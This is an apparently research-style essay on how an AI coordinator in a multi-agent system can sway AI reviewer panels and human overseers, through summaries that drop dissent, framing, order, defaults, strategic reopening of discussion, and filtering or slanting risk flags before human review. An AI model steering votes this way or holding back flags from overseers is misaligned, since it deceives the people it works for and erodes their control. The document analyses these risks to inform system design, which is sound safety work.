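*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of how models summarize disagreement. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. They scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

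The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The models' summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

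A second method used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. The groups of people picked by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 percent. When the researchers picked a "minority" of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

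But the scores came from another model, which the researchers trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated with people's own at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model they tried. If the scoring model is worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary, its errors could account for some of the gap. Some of the self-described minority opinions were also vague, including one that said only that more data was needed.

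The gaps are averages over many opinions, so they don't show how often a summary leaves out an objection entirely. That frequency matters more for the shop's panel, where the only dissent may be one objection from one reviewer.

Instructions can help, but not reliably. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues found that summaries with similar meanings can still suppress minority views. A check of overall similarity could therefore miss the omission. Another strategy is to have the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes. This can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger commercial models, but smaller models often do the first step poorly.

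Dissent can also disappear before anyone writes a summary. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. When agents wrote opinions from what they remembered about their users, the opinions in a discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, although only 33 opinions were written this way. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Even if a coordinator summarized the opinions written from memory perfectly, the summary might overstate how much the users agree.

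Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. Language models judged how well each statement represented the opinions and how useful it would be to someone drafting a policy. No method did best on both. A coordinator reporting to a manager who wants a clear plan therefore has a reason to leave out reservations, even if it favors no particular plan.

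## Wording, position and style of the options shown to language models

A coordinator can change the vote without changing the options or the facts, by presenting them differently. For example, it might write that a patch works on 80 percent of phones or that it fails on 20 percent. Both statements give the same information, so careful reviewers should vote the same way after reading either.

A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by presenting the same options or facts differently. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked people to choose between two programs. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read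 this version, 72 percent chose the first program. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first program, although the outcomes were identical to those in the first version.

### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four choices of this kind, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each worded both in terms of gains and in terms of losses. When the models had nothing else to read, all six chose the safe option less often when the text described losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Paraphrasing a scenario without switching between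 gains and losses also changed the gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model, so a gap measured with a single wording is only a rough estimate.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. The models were told either the chance that a plan would succeed or the chance that it would fail, and they answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4 percent of cases, but flipped it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 percent. In 92 percent of the changes, stating the chance of failure moved the answer one step away from approval, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

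Small steps like these can still decide a vote. If the shop needs two yes votes out of three, a reviewer that moves from "yes" to "uncertain" hurts the proposal as much as one that moves to "no".

The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is mixed. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. The reasoning models barely responded to whether the options were worded as gains or losses, while the conversational models responded strongly, more than people did. Comparisons between open models with different training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference.

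Ge and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro to be one of the steady models, but in Zhang and colleagues' test the wording changed its answer in 32.6 percent of cases and GPT-5's in 33.4 percent, which is about average for the seven models. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A model can calculate which gamble pays more on average, whatever the wording, but no calculation settles whether a patient should accept a treatment with a 40 percent chance of success. The shop's decision is more like the treatment choice, so I wouldn't count on reasoning to protect its reviewers from the effects of wording.

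### Yes, no and doing nothing

Models may also lean toward one answer whatever the question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o and three other models of its generation. The models recommended inaction more often than people did. Unlike people, they also leaned toward answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

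Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that researchers compared versions of the model Llama 3.1 to find the cause of both biases. The biases appeared in the version that its developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version from before fine-tuning. Training a model to be a good chatbot may therefore create these biases.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend wants to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for permission, and the model decides whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the model objects. A model that answers "no" both times does nothing both times, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. The models answered "no" to both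 versions in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27% | 17% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers picked dilemmas on which different moral theories disagree. The eight models averaged about 30 percent on the chosen set and 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool. The test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" always means inaction. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both versions in 23 percent of the dilemmas.

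The shop's coordinator could use either bias. If the reviewers lean toward "no", it could ask "Shall we switch the login off?" to favor keeping it on, or "Shall we keep the login on?" to favor switching it off. If they lean toward inaction, it could schedule the switch-off for midnight and ask whether anyone wants to stop it, which changes the default as well as the wording. Voters who prefer inaction might keep a default they would have rejected on its merits, which makes the power to set the default more valuable.

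### Position, labels and starting numbers

Researchers noticed the effect of position when they began using language models to judge other models' answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang and colleagues showed that the order of two answers could decide which one a judge preferred. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make the smaller model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order.

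Those judges are now several generations old. In a more recent test, Ge and colleagues found that order had almost no effect on reasoning models, though conversational models still responded strongly to which gamble came first. A coordinator that always lists its own recommendation first may therefore steer a panel of conversational models but have little effect on a panel of reasoning models.

The labels on the options can also affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral views of language models did not hold up, because the presentation of the options had distorted the results.

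An *anchor* is a number that pulls later estimates toward itself. The shop's coordinator could set one by mentioning 90 engineering hours before asking the reviewers how many to give the fix. The evidence on anchoring is thinner. Takenami and colleagues (2025) found an anchoring effect when language models negotiated prices, and a weaker one in reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 biases in 20 models and found each bias in at least some models. Neither study shows how far a number in a briefing would move a panel's estimate. Anchoring may also have affected Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, where facilitators repeated unusual proposals.

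### Number, length and style of the arguments

Voters usually read arguments along with the options, and a coordinator decides how many arguments to forward, how long they are and who writes them. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied how such features affect a "representative" agent that reads five other agents' answers and then decides alone. The representative collects other agents' work, as a coordinator does, but in this experiment it is in the position of a voter reading what a coordinator has forwarded.

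Ko and colleagues instructed some of the five peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the representative still answered correctly on one set of questions, where a short passage about people of different races contains the answer. GPT-4o wrote the misleading arguments for both rows.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
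| GPT-4o as representative | 99% | 99% | 98% | 79% | 60% | 52% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 83% | 72% |

Both models held firm until the wrong side had a majority. Following a majority can be sensible when an agent lacks the answer, but here the passage contained it. Reasoning helped on these questions, but not when the passage left the matter open and the right answer was "unknown". On those questions, three misleading peers lowered o4-mini's accuracy to 67 percent and GPT-4o's only to 88 percent.

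In an agent system, the coordinator partly controls how many separate opinions the voting agents see. For example, it could forward three workers' endorsements of a patch as separate messages but merge three objections into one.

The length of an argument had an uneven effect. Ko and colleagues lengthened a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized model, fell from 91 to 81 percent on the race questions with an answer in the passage. It hardly changed when the passage did not settle the answer, and it fell by less than two points on difficult exam questions. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so length alone may not explain the ten-point drop.

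Telling three misleading peers to stress their expertise, their logic or the reader's emotions lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by up to 7 points on the open-ended passages and had no effect when the passage gave the answer. For the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, these styles added nothing to the effect of the majority.

The writer's ability mattered more in some tasks. When the 7B model had to judge whether a request needed an outside tool, its accuracy was 46 percent with three misleading peers of its own size and 28 percent with three misleading 14B peers. A coordinator could assign its strongest worker to argue for patching and a weaker one to argue for replacement, perhaps innocently, because the patch is more urgent.

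Models may treat even an exact repetition of an option as support for it. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) had models choose among competing solutions to hard mathematics problems. They then asked again, showing the chosen solution once and its strongest rival twice. The models abandoned 60 percent of their wrong choices and 19 percent of their correct ones. Some choices would have changed whenever the models were asked again, but wrong choices were still much more likely to change than correct ones, even when the added solution was an exact copy. The solutions' style also mattered. Rewriting them all in the same plain prose, a safeguard discussed in a later section, maintained or raised accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons.

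### From one voter to a panel

A panel's vote can be more sensitive to wording than any of its members. Suppose a favorable description raises each of five reviewers' chance of approving the patch from 45 to 55 percent, and three votes are enough. If each reviewer approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a majority is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This gives about 41 percent for the first wording and 59 percent for the second, so a 10-point change in each reviewer shifts the result by 18 or 19 points.

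| Panel | Approval with the first wording | Approval with the second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of voters who always agree | 45% | 55% |
| 3 independent voters | 43% | 57% |
| 5 independent voters | 41% | 59% |
| 25 independent voters | 31% | 69% |

Adding voters can make a group more reliable because a majority vote cancels errors that differ from voter to voter. A reviewer who is too keen on the patch offsets one who is too wary. But the wording pushes all five reviewers in the same direction, so the errors it causes don't cancel. As the panel grows, individual errors matter less, and the outcome depends more on whether the typical voter is more or less than 50 percent likely to favor the patch, which the wording determines here.

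Voters that always agree behave like one voter, so the coordinator's wording affects the panel as much as it would affect a single member. Five copies of a model with the same instructions and little randomness would come close to this. More randomness would make their votes more independent but leave their shared bias in place, so the wording would have a larger effect on the result. Voters that respond to the wording differently would be more useful.

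A close vote is also needed for the panel to enlarge the effect of wording. If the better wording raised each reviewer's chance of approving from 10 to 20 percent, a panel of five would go from approving about 1 percent of the time to about 6 percent, a rise of about 5 points compared with 10 for each reviewer. All these figures are calculated rather than measured. The experiments on gain and loss wording tested models one at a time, so they did not measure how independent the members of a real panel are.

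### Whether more context removes the effect

Reviewers in a working system read much more than a two-line question, and the extra detail might outweigh the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand tested this by letting the models read up to four of seven cards before choosing. The cards gave details of each option, such as its cost, timing, reliability and worst case. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

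| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The objection is right about some models. GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met the researchers' standard for a negligible gap, which required the whole margin of error to stay within 10 points. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from one scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. It closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem, which may have been in the models' training data. Without that scenario, both models' gaps were 3 points or less whenever they had cards.

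The claim is wrong, or at least unproven, for the other models. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, ten still showed a clear effect and six were inconclusive. GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to wording with four cards than with none.

Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which would push a model toward the safe option under either wording. Some cards described what each option would save and others what it would lose, so a model could see both wordings whichever one the question used. The prompt's format also changed once cards were available.

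Showing models both wordings may be what makes their answers more consistent. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their questions in a natural, conversational style, the wording of the probability still changed the answer 34 percent of the time. Stating the chances of success and failure together cut this to 6.7 percent, about as often as the models' answers differed when the same question was asked twice. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced it only to 23 percent.

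If so, the amount of context matters less than who writes it. A coordinator that describes the patch only by its failures gives the reviewers only one wording, however long the description is. Reviewers that can open the test results and count the phones themselves are in a better position, but the models in these experiments couldn't do that.

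## Running the discussion between agents

A coordinator that runs a discussion decides when each agent speaks, whose messages it reads, and when the group stops talking and votes. Chairs of international negotiations do similar work for governments. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2006) asks why states give a chair control over the process and when chairs use that control to influence the outcome.

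Tallberg's article on the European Union presidency, which rotates among member governments, attributes a chair's influence to information and control over procedure. Governments have reasons to hide what they would accept, so talks can fail even when an acceptable deal exists. A chair who learns each side's limits can find that deal and use control over procedure to put it forward.

Suppose the shop's product reviewer and security reviewer each talk privately to the coordinator. The product reviewer could accept having the login off for up to six days, and the security reviewer needs it off for at least two. Both would accept any figure from two to six days, but only the coordinator knows that, so it can favor the product reviewer by proposing two or the security reviewer by proposing six. Tallberg (2009), in *Formal leadership*, makes the same point about states, arguing that a strong chair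 makes agreement more likely and can also favor the outcome the chair prefers.

Tallberg's evidence includes case studies of negotiations that Germany and France chaired. Nobody can rerun those negotiations under another chair, and a government that chairs negotiations is also a party to them. With AI agents, researchers can repeat a discussion under a different coordinator and give that coordinator no vote.

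### Who sees what

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes several formats for discussions between agents. In the "report" format, agents exchange messages only with a moderator. Only the moderator sees all the messages, which gives it an informational advantage like a chair's. In the "debate" format, the agents talk among themselves for a few rounds and then send their reasoning to the moderator, who opens the next round.

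Kaesberg cites two earlier studies in which the choice of format had little effect on accuracy. That doesn't rule out steering, because accuracy would stay the same if a moderator turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

Kaesberg's experiments had no moderator, but they suggest that the first message matters. With the small model Llama 3 8B, one agent proposed an answer and the others tended to agree with it or improve on it instead of starting over. When a decision needed agreement from only half the agents, 80 percent of discussions of general-knowledge questions ended in the first round. Having every agent write its own answer before reading the others' raised average accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions under almost every decision rule, though often only slightly.

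When a discussion ended without a winner, the software defaulted to the first agent's answer. Under approval voting, 59 percent of the general-knowledge discussions ran out of rounds because the agents approved so many answers that the top answers kept tying. A coordinator that chose the first speaker would therefore have decided whose answer was used in those discussions.

Voters may also see one another's votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 work together on 198 graduate-level science questions. At each step, a model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one. By default, the models could not see the votes so far or which model had proposed each answer.

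When the researchers showed the running votes, the first answer to receive a vote won 67.8 percent of the time, up from 54.1 percent. Some models cited the existing majority to explain their vote. But the models also saw the earlier voters' reasons, so the vote counts may not account for the whole increase.

When the answers carried the models' names, three of the four models voted for their own answers more often, and the share of questions that ended in a tie rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent. GPT-5's answer won on 40.9 percent of the questions, up from 29.8 percent when the answers were anonymous.

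This experiment had no coordinator, but in many systems the coordinator would control these settings. If the shop's coordinator showed votes as they came in and called first on a reviewer it expected to favor patching, it could give patching an early lead.

### Titles and tone

A coordinator that writes the other agents' instructions may also give them titles. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. The first speaker was always called "General Public". Its partner had either the same name or one of nine titles, such as Judge, Leader or Expert. At several points in the 12-turn conversation, the researchers asked the first speaker for its choice and compared it with its partner's choice at turn 2.

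In one version of the experiment, the researchers generated each conversation once, between two agents without titles, and then changed only the partner's name. The table shows how often the first speaker's choice matched its partner's on one set of 80 text pairs.

| Partner's title | GPT-4o, turn 1 | GPT-4o, turn 12 | DeepSeek R1, turn 1 | DeepSeek R1, turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
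| Judge | 54% | 60% | 88% | 99% |
| Expert | 65% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

The title mainly affected the agent that held it. A partner without a title usually made the same choice as the first speaker, while a titled partner was more likely to differ. When they differed, the first speaker nearly always adopted the titled partner's choice with DeepSeek R1. With GPT-4o it often didn't, partly because titled GPT-4o agents frequently rated the two texts equally, and the first speaker didn't adopt that rating. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works here because titled agents keep their positions while the others are flexible, not because the others actively defer.

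A coordinator that calls itself "Leader" but takes no side may gain little influence from the title. It might have more influence if it called the reviewer it agrees with "Expert", which could make that reviewer less likely to change its position.

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, tested how a moderator's tone affects a debate. Two agents running gpt-oss-20B debated 100 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their views. Both had instructions to be contrarian and persuasive. The moderator was either neutral or a "Consensus Builder" that prompted them to find common ground. After five rounds, software scored how similar in meaning the debaters' final positions were, with a maximum score of 1.

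Many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 under the neutral moderator. Fewer scored below 0.7 under the consensus builder, and the largest group fell between 0.8 and 0.95. The consensus builder brought the debaters' statements closer together, but they reported about the same confidence in their arguments as they did under the neutral moderator.

This is evidence that a moderator can affect whether agents agree, but it doesn't show which side gave way. The score is a rough measure, since two statements on the same topic can use similar language and still disagree. The debaters also didn't have to decide anything. But in a panel that needs unanimity to act, a moderator that increases agreement could change the result without favoring either side, because fewer discussions would end with the default.

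Less contrarian agents may not need the push. In another 362 debates, with smaller models and a neutral moderator, the average similarity was already 0.88 after three rounds and rose only to 0.89 after seven.

### When to reopen and when to stop

*Leadership as Coordination Control* tests coordinators that have no vote in a real group decision. Three agents first answer a question independently. The experiment reuses these same answers with every coordinator, so all coordinators start from the same point. The coordinator then decides what the agents do next, and the agents choose the final answer by majority vote.

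Most of the coordinators are simple programs based on theories of human leadership:

- The *transactional* program accepts answers or asks for revisions, and stops once two of the three agents agree.
- The *transformational* program announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore.
- The *situational* program reopens the discussion when the agents split or their reasons seem to conflict, and otherwise closes it.

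The programs made the most difference when Llama 4 Scout judged whether everyday behavior was socially acceptable. The answer that most agents gave at first was right only 42.7 percent of the time.

| Procedure | Final answer matched the first majority | Wrong first majorities corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion without a coordinator | 92% | 4% | 43.3% |
| Transactional | 98% | 1% | 43.0% |
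| Transformational | 88% | 14% | 48.3% |
| Situational | 73% | 29% | 51.3% |

Neither program had a vote. Given the same initial answers, the situational program led the group away from its first majority in 27 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the transactional program.

In one case, two of the three agents answered that it was acceptable for someone to drag their partner to a movie. The third correctly answered that it was unacceptable, and after the program reopened the discussion, one of the other two switched to its answer. In another case, all three correctly said that people shouldn't feed their pets leftovers against a vet's advice. The program found signs of conflict in their reasons and reopened the discussion, and all three switched to the same wrong answer.

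Whether reopening helps depends on how often the first majority is wrong. If that share is *w*, the program corrects a fraction *r* of wrong majorities and spoils a fraction *b* of right ones, then

change in accuracy = *w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *b*.

Across all the main tests, the situational program corrected 14 percent of wrong majorities and turned 4.1 percent of right ones wrong. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if the first majority is wrong more than about 23 percent of the time.

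Timing also matters. Accuracy on the social questions fell from 51.7 to 47.7 percent when the experimenters replaced the situational program's trigger with random reopening at about the same overall rate.

A coordinator could steer the group toward its preferred option by stopping the discussion when that option is ahead and asking for another round when it is behind. Suppose patching has a 50 percent chance of leading after the first round, and reopening changes the majority a quarter of the time. A coordinator that favors patching and can reopen once would get it 62.5 percent of the time. If each new vote were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the coordinator would get patching 75 percent of the time with one reopening and 87.5 percent with two. The programs in the experiment don't favor any option, so we don't know whether a language model would do this.

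The same study's language-model coordinator made almost no difference with gpt-oss-120b. With Gemma 4 31B, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points on all four sets of questions, compared with counting the first answers. On the social questions, it led the group away from 24 percent of correct majorities and corrected fewer than 2 percent of wrong ones. Nothing in the set-up gave this coordinator a preferred answer, so it clearly steered the group harmfully without being asked to.

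### Different answers without better answers

The programs changed groups' answers more reliably than they improved them. Testing three programs with three models on four sets of questions gave 36 results. Only two showed a statistically significant gain over counting the agents' first answers as votes, both for Llama 4 Scout on the social questions. On a mixed set of questions, groups using the situational program moved away from their first majority answer more often than groups using the transactional one. This was true for every model, but accuracy hardly differed.

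| Model | How much more often the situational program left the first majority | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.4 points | +1.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.8 points | −1.3 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.4 points | +2.2 points |

Corrections and new mistakes partly cancel out. A group can also move from one wrong answer to another, which changes the decision without changing accuracy.

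In experiments on voting, Kaesberg found that changing what voters knew when they voted had little effect on accuracy. Tian and colleagues found that such changes affected which answer won, but they did not measure accuracy in that experiment. Choosing the right answer whenever at least one model had it would have raised their system's accuracy on the science questions by only about eight points, from 87.4 to 95.5 percent.

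Hard mathematics is an exception to the pattern of small effects on accuracy. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Gemma 4 31B scored 94.4 percent on competition problems when its agents discussed them without a coordinator, 90.0 percent with the transactional program, and 85.6 percent with the situational one. Agents can often spot wrong numerical answers by checking them, so they already fixed many errors in free discussion, and the programs sometimes ended that discussion too soon.

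The shop's choice between patching and replacement has no answer key, so accuracy couldn't be used to test its coordinator at all.

### When the chair makes the decision

Most of these experiments only partly reproduce the role of the shop's coordinator. Reza's moderator has no vote, but the other agents don't either. The titled agents in Choi and colleagues' experiment argue for their own views, and Tian and colleagues' system has no coordinator. Only *Leadership as Coordination Control* combines a group decision with a coordinator that has no say in the final choice, apart from deciding when to stop.

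The effects can be far larger when the chair also makes the decision. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents, using 20 published cases in which wear in the neck had damaged the patient's spinal cord. The chair alone chose whether to operate now, order more tests or do something else.

The researchers used a replay design to hold the evidence constant. For each case, five agents wrote their reports on the patient's history, scans and risks once, and the program inserted those reports word for word into every run. A deputy then gave its opinion, a rehabilitation physician replied, and the chair decided. Only the instructions to the chair and the deputy changed, so any difference between versions had to come from those instructions or from the models' randomness. The researchers ran each case three times with each chair to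 estimate that randomness.

| Chair | Operate now | Test first | Surgery planned, now or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 42% | 100% |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% |

The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. Even the avoidant chair planned to operate in 88 percent of runs, usually after more tests.

One case shows how much that choice could depend on the chair. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona chose surgery in one run, more tests in another and conservative care in the third. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery all three times and never mentioned the fluid.

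Some of the instructions came close to telling the chair what to decide. They told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and the avoidant one to seek more evidence and prefer not to operate. But when the researchers described only the chair's personality and didn't mention treatment or procedure, the autocratic chair still operated at once in 77.5 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for the avoidant chair.

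The deputy's instructions changed along with the chair's. When the chair was autocratic, for example, the deputy was told to offer a single cautious option and soften its disagreement. The experiment therefore can't separate the chair's contribution from the deputy's. The chair also spoke only after the deputy and the rehabilitation physician, so it had little opportunity to influence what they said.

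The consultative chair is probably a better guide to what a coordinator without a vote could do. Its instructions were mostly about running the discussion. It had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions and respond to reasonable objections. Discussions lasted 1.85 rounds on average, compared with 1.07 without a persona, and the deputy raised 6.2 objections per run instead of 3.4. Groups decided to operate now 52 percent of the time, down from 57 percent, a small difference that chance could easily explain.

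That comparison is still indirect because the consultative chair also made the final decision. A cleaner test would give a panel of voting agents the same reports in every run and change only the instructions of a coordinator that has no vote.

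## Coordinators between AI agents and their human overseers

In many agent systems, a person has the final say over what the agents may do. That person can't read everything, so a coordinator may sort and summarize the agents' work first. The steps from an agent's action to the person's decision form an *oversight pipeline*.

### From action to approval

Suppose the shop lets its worker agents carry out the login fix themselves, and a panel of three employees must approve anything risky.

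1. A worker agent proposes an action, such as editing a file or resetting a group of customer accounts.
2. Checkers, which may be other models or simple rules, flag the proposals that look risky. The rest go ahead.
3. The coordinator reads the flags, clears the ones it considers harmless, and sends the others to the panel with a short description of each.
4. The panel approves or blocks each action it receives.
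5. If the panel doesn't answer by a deadline, a default applies.

The coordinator has no vote in step 4, but clearing a flag in step 3 has the same effect as approving the action, and the shop may not count it as a decision. The coordinator also writes the descriptions, so it could describe the same action as "refresh old login sessions" or "log out 40,000 customers". If it also sets the deadline or the default, it affects what happens to requests the panel never gets to.

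Some working systems already have models write flags for people to read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that Anthropic uses to find misuse of its Claude models. After each response, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

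Even a 1 percent false-positive rate can produce too many flags for human reviewers. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a checker that caught 78 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would raise 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. A person or program then has to choose which flags the reviewers read.

### What a better panel can't fix

Suppose the shop's workers propose 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The checkers flag 100 actions, including all 20 harmful ones. The coordinator clears 60 of the flagged actions and sends the other 40 to the human overseers. Those 40 include only 12 of the harmful actions.

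If the panel catches 90 percent of the 12 harmful actions it sees, it stops 10.8 on average, or 54 percent of all 20. A perfect panel would stop 60 percent, because the other eight never reach it. If slanted descriptions cut the panel's catch rate to 70 percent, it stops 42 percent of the 20.

| Harmful actions passed up | Share the panel catches | Harmful actions stopped | Share of all harm stopped |
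|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 90% | 18 | 90% |
| 12 of 20 | 100% | 12 | 60% |
| 12 of 20 | 90% | 10.8 | 54% |
| 12 of 20 | 70% | 8.4 | 42% |

The last column is the share of harmful actions passed to the panel multiplied by the share the panel caught. Training the panel to catch every harmful action it sees would add 6 points to the 54 percent, while getting the coordinator to pass on two more harmful actions would add 9. The shop might still spend its money on the panel, because the panel's errors are easier to notice. An audit of the panel's 40 decisions would show a catch rate of 90 percent whether the coordinator had held back eight harmful actions or none.

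Missed flags multiply through in the same way. If the checkers flagged only 78 percent of the harmful actions and the coordinator passed up 60 percent of those, the ordinary panel would stop 42 percent. (This borrows the figure from Zhang and colleagues as an illustration. They compared their method with another classifier, so the share of truly harmful conversations it catches could be higher or lower.)

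If the coordinator sent the panel every flag, the panel would have 100 requests to read instead of 40. If the extra work led it to skim and its catch rate fell below 54 percent, it would stop less harm than it did with the coordinator's selection, even though the coordinator filters badly.

The default also matters apart from its effect on how people vote. Suppose the panel answers only three quarters of the 40 requests in time. If unanswered actions go ahead, the panel stops 8.1 harmful actions, or about 41 percent. If the system blocks unanswered actions, the total rises to 11.1, or about 56 percent, but the system also blocks seven harmless actions that nobody has looked at. A shop in a hurry to fix its login might not accept that.

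### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from actual influence over decisions in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth, and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. An informed superior picks the project they like best, while an uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's recommendation if the two have similar enough interests.

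If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate gets its way with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

This is the subordinate's real authority. Suppose the shop's coordinator is informed 90 percent of the time. If the manager is informed 80 percent of the time, the coordinator's real authority is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. If the manager gets busier and is informed only 30 percent of the time (*E* = 0.3), the coordinator's real authority rises to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. The manager has the same formal right to overrule the coordinator in both cases. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority.

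Whether this harms the manager depends on how closely the manager and coordinator agree. If the manager values their own favorite project at 1 and the coordinator's favorite at *a*, the manager's expected payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*. With *E* at 30 percent and *e* at 90 percent, the payoff is 0.87 if *a* is 0.9 but only 0.43 if *a* is 0.2.

The model also shows why a sensible overseer might read less and less. Suppose that being informed with probability *E* takes the manager *E*²/2 in time and effort. The best choice is then *E* = 1 − *ea*. A manager who thinks the coordinator's favorite is worth 0.5 will choose to be informed 55 percent of the time. One who thinks it is worth 0.9 will choose 19 percent, and the coordinator's real authority rises from about 41 to 73 percent. It is rational to check less after a long run of good recommendations, but that run may be only weak evidence about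 the next decision, especially if the manager never saw what the coordinator left out.

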